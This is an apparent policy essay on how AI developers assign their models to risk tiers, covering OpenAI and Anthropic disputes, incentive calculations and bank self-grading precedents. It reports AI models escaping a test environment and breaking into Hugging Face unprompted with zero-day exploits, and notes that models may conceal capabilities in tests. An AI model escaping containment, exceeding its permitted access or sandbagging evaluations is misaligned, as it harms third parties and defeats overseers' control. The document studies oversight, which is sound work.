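When a tier's definition is unclear, more data won't settle whether a model has reached it. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement is to produce a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up "for several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has defined neither a generational improvement nor "several months". Two people with a complete history of OpenAI's models could therefore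 disagree about whether one had reached the tier. The paper proposes a numerical threshold instead, under which OpenAI would halt once its models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would do the measuring.

People can agree on a model's score and still dispute whether a limit applies to that model. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is arguably greater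 with models that act as agents.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and a dispute arose over whether its existing evaluations still applied. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Outsiders could not settle the dispute by reading Google's policy, but Google's records would show whether Gallagher is right.

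Anyone can publish an objection to a classification, but few can require a reply. California's DMV could ask Tesla what level of automation its software had and get a letter back, whereas an AI company is free to ignore questions from the Midas Project.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three words in a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model to pass the company's warning scores on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. It completed 80 percent of the network scenarios, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High tier. The model solved none of the more realistic multi-stage scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

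OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that tier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. The difference didn't matter much for the dispute that followed, since OpenAI had accepted the tier and said it was activating the safeguards that went with it.

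OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards required at each tier. For High in cybersecurity, these include protections "against misalignment" that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". The protections, with examples in Appendix C.2, are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

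OpenAI pointed to the risk column, where a sentence beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" warns that models able to get around OpenAI's technical restrictions "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI argued that the safeguards apply only to a model with both High cybersecurity capability and this kind of autonomy. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

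This was mainly a dispute about what OpenAI was obliged to do, and OpenAI's reading has some merit. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so it makes sense to ask which risk each one addresses. If a model can't act alone for long, most of the danger described in the risk column disappears, along with most of the reason for the safeguard.

The critics have the better reading of the text, however. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but it does include other conditions, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment". This suggests that OpenAI would have included an autonomy condition if it had intended one. The appendix that the duty cites is even stronger evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims a developer can make to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which a developer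 would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way of meeting the duty. If it meant that the duty never arose, as OpenAI argues, the claim would have little use.

The two readings place different burdens of proof on OpenAI. If the duty applied, the company had to demonstrate that the model lacked long-range autonomy or that other adequate protections were in place. Otherwise, it only had to say that it had found no such autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which happened only after the fact, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

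OpenAI also used two standards of evidence in one document. It assigned the High tier on a rule-out standard, but for autonomy it used something closer to a rule-in standard, reporting that it did "not yet have evidence" of the capability. If it had applied the stricter rule-out standard to both, it would probably have had to treat the model as autonomous too.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work on hard cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI thought the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular's testers often had to restart the model because it gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said internal experts, including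 the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also read AI safety policies closely, came to the same conclusion, but none of the three had the power to make OpenAI act. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on which reading is correct.

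A court might not side with the critics. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and judges are generally more reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule.

### The unreleased model of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and treated as High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable prototype that only OpenAI's staff could use. No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and along the way they had exploited previously unknown software flaws, called zero-days.

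Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Calvin said it "looks awfully like" the prototype had met the criteria for Critical. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going further, as the framework requires.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that use them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

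Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" put the models over the threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he also pointed out that the phrase "all severity levels" may require a model to find the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it wasn't clear that the models had done so. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model could do the same to "many" critical systems.

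The case based on attack strategies is stronger because that route doesn't require many targets or every level of severity. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". But Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target, and a new path through a network may not amount to a new strategy, since some of the techniques were familiar. It is also hard to judge how general the goal was. OpenAI's August 26 technical report on the incident left out the prompt researchers had given the models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

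Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI had described the High tier in similar terms. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, it said that High included models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". That covers much of what happened in July. Someone relying on this description could accept every fact about the break-in and still conclude that the models were firmly High. The line between the tiers would then depend on the words "many", "all" and "novel", and the framework gives no count or test for any of them.

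A defender of OpenAI could also argue that the threshold doesn't cover the attack, because the threshold describes "a model" and the attack shows what hundreds of agents can do with a great deal of computing power. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found that about 700 agents took part, and some of the models had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy.

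The framework settles most of that argument. OpenAI is supposed to evaluate models at their most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Tests with large budgets and reduced refusals are therefore close to the intended conditions for determining a tier. The framework doesn't address how many copies of a model can work together before the result is no longer evidence about the model itself.

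Keeping the prototype internal didn't exempt it. OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier, and its duties for the Critical level apply whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI could still have argued that a prototype under evaluation wasn't yet deployed. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

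### What OpenAI said about the prototype

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On July 28 OpenAI said that it had never intended to release the prototype and had since deactivated and encrypted it. It also said it would take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework once its review was complete.

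On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a different model from the prototype. In the same announcement, it wrote that it had assessed "previous models, including GPT-5.6-Sol" as High. Those models could include the prototype, but OpenAI didn't mention it by name except to say that Astra had not been involved in the break-in. Astra reached Critical in September and was the first OpenAI model in that tier, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. OpenAI had therefore not publicly classified the prototype as Critical, and it doesn't appear to have published its reasons.

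A fairly innocent explanation for the silence is that OpenAI, having already shut the prototype down, saw little point in classifying a model that nobody could use. If the duty to halt development covers only the model that reached the tier, OpenAI had in effect already complied. But the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" without specifying of what. If the duty also covers successors built with the same methods, a Critical determination in July could have stopped much more than one prototype.

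The July incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that it didn't need the safeguards against misalignment because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston said that the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". That question is hard to answer even on OpenAI's own reading, because GPT-5.6 Sol was classified as High and the models had kept up a cyberattack for days without human direction. OpenAI's best reply would be that a test of hacking ability is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but it would then have to explain why hundreds of agents running at once didn't count as one.

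### Who could have answered, and how fast

| Open question | Kind of dispute | Who had the power to answer | Answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does High in cybersecurity always require safeguards against misalignment? | Duty | OpenAI, or a court if the Attorney General sued under SB 53 | OpenAI said no; no known ruling |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | Facts | OpenAI, or the same court with expert evidence | OpenAI said no, based on proxy tests |
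| Did the July prototype fit the wording of Critical? | Meaning | OpenAI, possibly a court | None apparently published |
| Was the July test a "large-scale internal deployment"? | Scope | OpenAI, possibly a court | None apparently published |
| Who could make OpenAI name the prototype's tier? | Standing | Possibly a court, by ordering it to produce its records | None so far |

Only OpenAI could have answered quickly, as it showed in August when it reached a conclusion about Astra after a few days of evaluations. METR and Redwood, the outsiders who knew most about the July incident, had no authority over the tier. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

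Public officials had more power but were asking about matters other than the classification. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general objected in a letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could answer a charge under those laws without classifying the prototype. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's rules on reporting serious incidents may not cover a model that the company never released.

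California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the break-in, and wants the company to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype and released Astra when the state filed.

Courts are slow partly because they have to establish facts, but the February dispute required little fact-finding. The framework and the system card were public, and the main question was how to read one table. A qualified outsider with authority over the wording could have answered it within days, without seeing the model or any confidential data. Gallagher points out that companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors check them against. In the United States, a separate board of experts writes those rules, and a federal regulator oversees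 the board. An AI company could name an outside interpreter for its own framework now and agree to accept the interpreter's answers.

An interpreter could not have done as much in July. It could have ruled on what "all severity levels" means or whether a mass evaluation counts as deployment, but to classify the prototype it would also have needed the missing prompt, the full logs and someone able to judge how serious the flaws were. OpenAI would have had to hand over the prompt and logs while it was still working out what its models had done.

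## Strategic self-assessment and how it differs from error

When OpenAI determined in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it no longer had to show that it had adequate safeguards against misalignment. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the opposite one had been less burdensome. If it would not have, the determination was a strategic self-assessment, one in which the tier's burdens or benefits for the company influenced the result.

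The definition concerns why a company chose a tier, not whether the tier is right. A company can also assess itself strategically without meaning to, because people who want to launch a product look harder for mistakes in a result that would delay it. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up questions in its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 may have been an example.

| | What the company does | Would a different cost have changed the decision? | Position under SB 53, California's frontier AI law |
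|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Gets a fact or a calculation wrong | No | No penalty for a false statement that was reasonable and in good faith |
| Reasonable discretion | Picks one of several defensible readings of the evidence | No | Probably no false statement to penalise |
| Strategic self-assessment | Picks a reading partly because of what the tier would cost or earn | Yes | Unclear, because the statement may be true, or the lack of good faith hard to prove |
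| Fraud | States something it knows to be false | Usually | Up to $1 million per violation |

A report can look the same whether the company used reasonable discretion or chose strategically. Fraud is easier to prove because there is usually a result that contradicts the published one. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. Those records could help an investigator prove a statement false, but they would rarely show why the developer preferred one test to another.

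### Anthropic's shortfalls of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls from its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The least likely to have been strategic was a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. Better elicitation tends to raise a model's scores, so a company that wanted to stay in a lower tier would have had more reason to test on time with weaker elicitation.

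The missing elicitation techniques look more suspicious because leaving them out lowers scores, but this happens whether or not the testers intend it. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in its internal report on the model's capabilities and began to track them systematically.

Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy that its policy named, although the policy could be read as requiring Anthropic to update it first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. If so, replacing them was a reasonable use of discretion, but outsiders would need the model's results on both sets of tasks to check.

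The fourth shortfall was that Anthropic's tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. After this shortfall and the late evaluations, the company relaxed the requirements it had missed. One of the two lessons it drew from the year was that its policies needed "more flexibility". There were sensible reasons for both changes, but a company that can loosen a requirement after missing it will have fewer failures to report.

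Honest error under time pressure still seems the best explanation for the 2024 faults. Anthropic judged that its models were well short of the thresholds, so better scores probably wouldn't have moved any of them into a higher tier. It also published the faults itself.

Comparing a company's tests for dangerous capabilities with the tests it uses in advertising would reveal more about its motives. Suppose it gives a model ten attempts and its best software when a high score would attract customers, but only one attempt when a high score would impose new obligations on the company. Inexperience can't explain that difference, though the company might have a technical reason for it.

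### Four premises and their weaknesses

The argument that companies will place their models in too low a tier has four premises: companies know more than outsiders, higher tiers cost them money, thresholds leave them discretion, and outsiders seldom catch a misclassification.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also relies on the first premise when it proposes that outside auditors should get "deep, secure access to non-public information". Without such access, auditors mostly can't see how hard a company tried to elicit a model's abilities. But a company that knows more about its tests doesn't necessarily know what its model can do. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic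 cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. If the gap is real, Anthropic may have underestimated its own model, which would be an error rather than a strategy.

How much a higher tier burdens a company varies a great deal. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready when it launched Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical. Stein-Perlman doesn't expect evaluation results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If that is right, companies have little reason to distort the results, but the tiers also do little to protect people.

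Vague thresholds make it easier for a developer to choose the more convenient tier. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained what result would have crossed the threshold. But OpenAI also used its discretion in the other direction, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. The third premise therefore predicts a bias towards lower tiers only if the second also holds.

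Stein-Perlman found no mechanism for holding companies accountable for how well they run their tests or interpret the results. But once a company releases a model, millions of users can discover abilities that its testers missed. Employees may also come forward. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are the most likely to have seen the tests, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against them if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, contractors lost this protection before the bill passed, which could matter for outside testers whom a company hires. The small number of known cases could mean either that companies are rarely caught or that they rarely misclassify.

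Together, the premises imply that companies have a motive and an opportunity, but they don't show that any particular company has acted on them. The motive is stronger the more a delay would cost and the less a company risks by avoiding it.

### When under-classifying pays

Let G be what a company gains by avoiding a delay, p the chance that someone detects the misclassification and the company is punished for it, and F the penalty. For a company that cares only about money, under-classifying pays when

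G > p × F

F is $1 million for one violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by early April 2026, or $2.5 billion a month, according to a passage quoted in *Against Credulous AI Hype*. To illustrate G, suppose that a higher tier would delay a new model by 30 days and that the delay would cost 4 percent of a month's revenue, or $100 million.

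Even if detection were certain, the company would pay $1 million to gain $100 million. The penalty is about what seven hours of delay would cost the company. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, but even the higher figure would have been only a tenth of the gain. A prosecutor might establish several violations, but it would take a hundred at the maximum penalty to cancel out the gain.

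The calculation changes if a regulator catches the misclassification before release, because the company then loses the $100 million as well as paying the penalty. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of case. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, misreporting stops being profitable once the probability of being caught, p, reaches G/(G + F), where G is the gain from misreporting and F is the penalty. With a $100 million gain and a $1 million penalty, that threshold is about 99 percent.

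Fines are only part of what a company risks. Let R be the damage to its reputation if someone exposes the misclassification, D the damages it would owe after a serious accident, and h the extra chance of such an accident because the model had weaker safeguards. Under-classifying now pays when

G > p × (F + R) + h × D

Suppose, again only for illustration, that R is $2 billion and D is $10 billion.

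| What the company risks | Chance of detection at which under-classifying stops paying |
|---|---|
| The $1 million penalty | None, since even certain detection is too cheap |
| The penalty and $2 billion in lost reputation | 5 percent |
| The same, plus a 0.2 percent chance of owing $10 billion | 4 percent |
| The same, but with a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion | Zero, since the expected damages already equal the gain |

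In this example, nearly all the deterrence comes from reputation and liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a similar calculation for a data-protection law under which the maximum penalty is 25 times the annual cost of complying. There, a company complies once the chance that a breach both occurs and is detected exceeds 2.9 percent, so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. By contrast, California's fine in the example above would be too small to deter even with perfect detection.

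Larger fines would deter fraud more than they would deter self-serving judgement calls. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that no finite penalty can deter a profitable misreport that nobody can detect. A self-serving judgement call on an ambiguous test is close to undetectable, because an investigator may find no record that contradicts it. Liability for accidents works better, since a victim can sue over the harm without proving that the company chose the wrong tier. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest catastrophes, which the tiers are supposed to prevent.

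The model also leaves out conscience. Under-classifying is less attractive than it appears in these calculations when leaders care about the harm itself or researchers would resign over a false safety claim.

### Where a company can use its discretion

A company can lower a model's tier without falsifying a score if it makes a series of smaller choices, each of which an honest company might also make.

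| Choice | How it can lower the tier | An honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests count | Relying on the tests the model still fails | Old tests become too easy to be informative |
| Elicitation effort | Giving the model few attempts or poor tools | Staff time and computing power are limited |
| Timing | Testing before the last improvements, or stopping once the results are reassuring | Safeguards have to be ready before release |
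| Model version | Testing an early version, or one trained to refuse | The final version may not exist yet, and customers will use the one that refuses |
| Wording | Clarifying a threshold so that it is harder to reach | The old wording was ambiguous |

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. As Stein-Perlman describes, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. In reporting on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out a higher tier. It then reported that its next models were below the threshold on that benchmark, but did not repeat the warning.

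The choice of version matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

Wording is the hardest choice to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling productivity would probably less than double progress, which makes the clarified threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said the change didn't significantly alter the policy's substance. It announced in November that it had met the threshold, so it is unlikely to have changed the wording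 only to avoid doing so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models may also conceal their true capabilities in tests. A company can therefore place a model too low even if it makes all of these choices honestly.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the value of looking dangerous

A company can also gain by exaggerating how dangerous its model is, since a model that can break into well-defended software is presumably good at other difficult work. Critics accused Anthropic of this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave about 40 selected organisations access, according to *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'* (Small, 2026). Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so this was a public claim about danger and not a formal determination, but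 the incentive to exaggerate is the same for both.

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, called the announcement fear-based marketing, as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Gary Marcus, who had less of a commercial interest, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with a standard protection switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He felt that "we were played". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, similarly thought that the one benchmark result he discussed, a rise from 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 83.1 percent for Mythos, seemed like solid progress rather than a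 frightening leap.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found a real improvement, reporting "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism over the model, was undecided, putting the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

The most thorough check, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), separated finding flaws in software from building attacks that exploit them, two abilities that much of the argument had mixed together. It measured the second by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

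The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its abilities weren't just "hype".

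Some of the disagreement came from the choice of model version. Several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The sceptics who relied on those comparisons made an honest mistake, and a company could choose the wrong tier through the same kind of mistake.

Epoch AI's findings make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, but they don't show why it publicised the danger as it did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the limited release, but allowed that the caution might be justified. As long as its model outperformed its competitors', Anthropic had little to lose by generating excitement before a wider release. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious release was justified and that the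 company believes its own safety arguments, but observes that these arguments are repeatedly good for business. An assessment can be both sincere and strategic, because money can influence what people believe.

Appearing dangerous can also hurt a developer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had reason to play down the danger in June, after having reason to stress it in April, but both statements may be accurate because the June one concerned a single technique.

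### Whether the upward classifications refute the argument

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went in 2025 from denying that their models had dangerous biology capabilities to saying that their strongest models might have them. In 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in its High tier and Astra in Critical. These decisions show that companies do not always choose the lower tier.

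These cases are weaker evidence against the incentive model, which predicts under-classification only when the higher tier's requirements are burdensome. Anthropic moved Opus 4 up when it had the necessary protections ready, but kept Opus 4.6 below the higher weapons threshold, despite its doubts, when it had barely defined the protections for that tier. This fits the incentive model, although the test results were also a reason to choose the lower tier.

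Another determination about Opus 4.6 fits the model of strategic self-assessment badly. Anthropic had little to lose by finding that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automated research, yet it determined that the system fell short. The simplest explanation is that its staff believed this.

The theory could become impossible to refute. If a low tier shows that a company wanted to avoid burdens and a high tier shows that it wanted attention, no determination could count in the company's favour. The most informative cases are when a company accepts a higher tier that burdens it heavily and brings little publicity. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra in August was a real sacrifice, but by announcing it the company also publicised how capable its next model was. Anthropic's November determination about automated research is similarly ambiguous because it appeared in a share prospectus,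 where faster progress may appeal to investors as well as worry them.

Banks and aircraft makers have assessed their own risks for decades, but AI companies have been classifying their models for only about three years. That record is too short to show whether their mistakes tend to put models in the cheaper tier.

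## What happened when banks and aircraft makers graded themselves

A large bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and those estimates determine how much capital it must hold. An aircraft maker grades how severe the effects of each system failure could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly it must analyse the system. Researchers and accident investigators have compared some of these estimates and grades with what later happened. Such comparisons are rarely possible yet for the tiers AI companies assign.

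### How a bank's forecast sets its capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel accords, international standards that national regulators write into law, require capital worth 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the first accord, from 1988, a corporate loan normally had a weight of 100 percent. A €100 loan to a company therefore required €8 of capital regardless of how likely the company was to default, which encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies that paid more interest.

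Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold, so it can lend more with the same shareholders' money. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

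### One borrower, two estimates

German banks moved to the new model-based approach one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021) to test whether banks' estimates changed when capital requirements depended on them. Their data covered loans from 2008 to 2012, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample used the model-based approach.

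For the same company in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set capital requirements than when they weren't, which reduced the requirements by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The loans with the lower estimates defaulted slightly more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them (8.8 percent on average, against 7.9 percent), which suggests that someone at the bank knew they were risky. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than the rules required. The gap was widest for the borrowers that looked safest. Banks had to hold €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to them, but the actual default rates implied €6.10.

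The errors were mostly in loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing borrowers barely moved when a portfolio switched over, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their numbers, and a sudden drop would have alerted the supervisor. A loan officer may instead have left out unflattering impressions of a new borrower's management, for example. A more innocent possibility is that a bank whose model was too optimistic about a company was more likely to win its business. Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud and can't rule out this innocent explanation, though it doesn't explain the interest rates well.

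The models used to set capital were better than the others at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not. A supervisor who checked only how well the models ranked borrowers would have been impressed.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' risk estimates between 2010 and 2013 for about 15,000 large American loans, each made jointly by several banks. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loan, while another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and a bank's estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell. The gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was as large as one percentage point in the probability of default, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third. The study didn't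 check the estimates against actual defaults, so it shows bias relative to other banks but not which bank was right. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reached the same main conclusion.

### Accurate on average, wrong in the crisis

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading. They report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators check this estimate by counting the days when losses are larger, which is called back-testing. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from these reports, covering 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013.

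An honest and accurate bank should have about 0.63 such days a quarter. The overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when accurate figures mattered most. After controlling for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks, Begley and colleagues still found that a bank whose capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more such days in the next quarter.

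The penalty for too many bad days is milder than it looks. The capital requirement for trading is the reported risk times a multiplier, which, as Begley and colleagues set out, starts at 3 and rises to 3.4 after five bad days in a year and to 4 after ten. Suppose a bank reports only 75 percent of its true risk. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it should have about ten bad days a year and end up with the highest multiplier. It must then hold

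4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true risk,

exactly what an honest bank holds from the start. In the meantime it has operated with a quarter less capital. Extra scrutiny from supervisors costs money too, but the multiplier by itself only takes back the advantage.

### What bank regulators changed

The Basel Committee, which writes the accords, responded in 2017 by limiting how far banks' models could lower their capital requirements. An input floor sets a minimum for the estimated probability of default. An output floor requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give, and the European Union is phasing it in until 2030. A bank that lent only to the German companies that looked safest would have to hold at least €5.80 of capital per €100 lent, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. The drawback is that a bank whose borrowers really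 are that safe must hold nearly as much as one whose borrowers aren't, which is the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

Supervisors also examined the models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. In 2021 it reported that the work had raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent. Examiners can therefore find and correct low figures, but this result doesn't show how much of the shortfall they missed.

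Another method is to have several banks rate the same benchmark portfolio, which exposes outliers. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank might then report what it expects its rivals to report.

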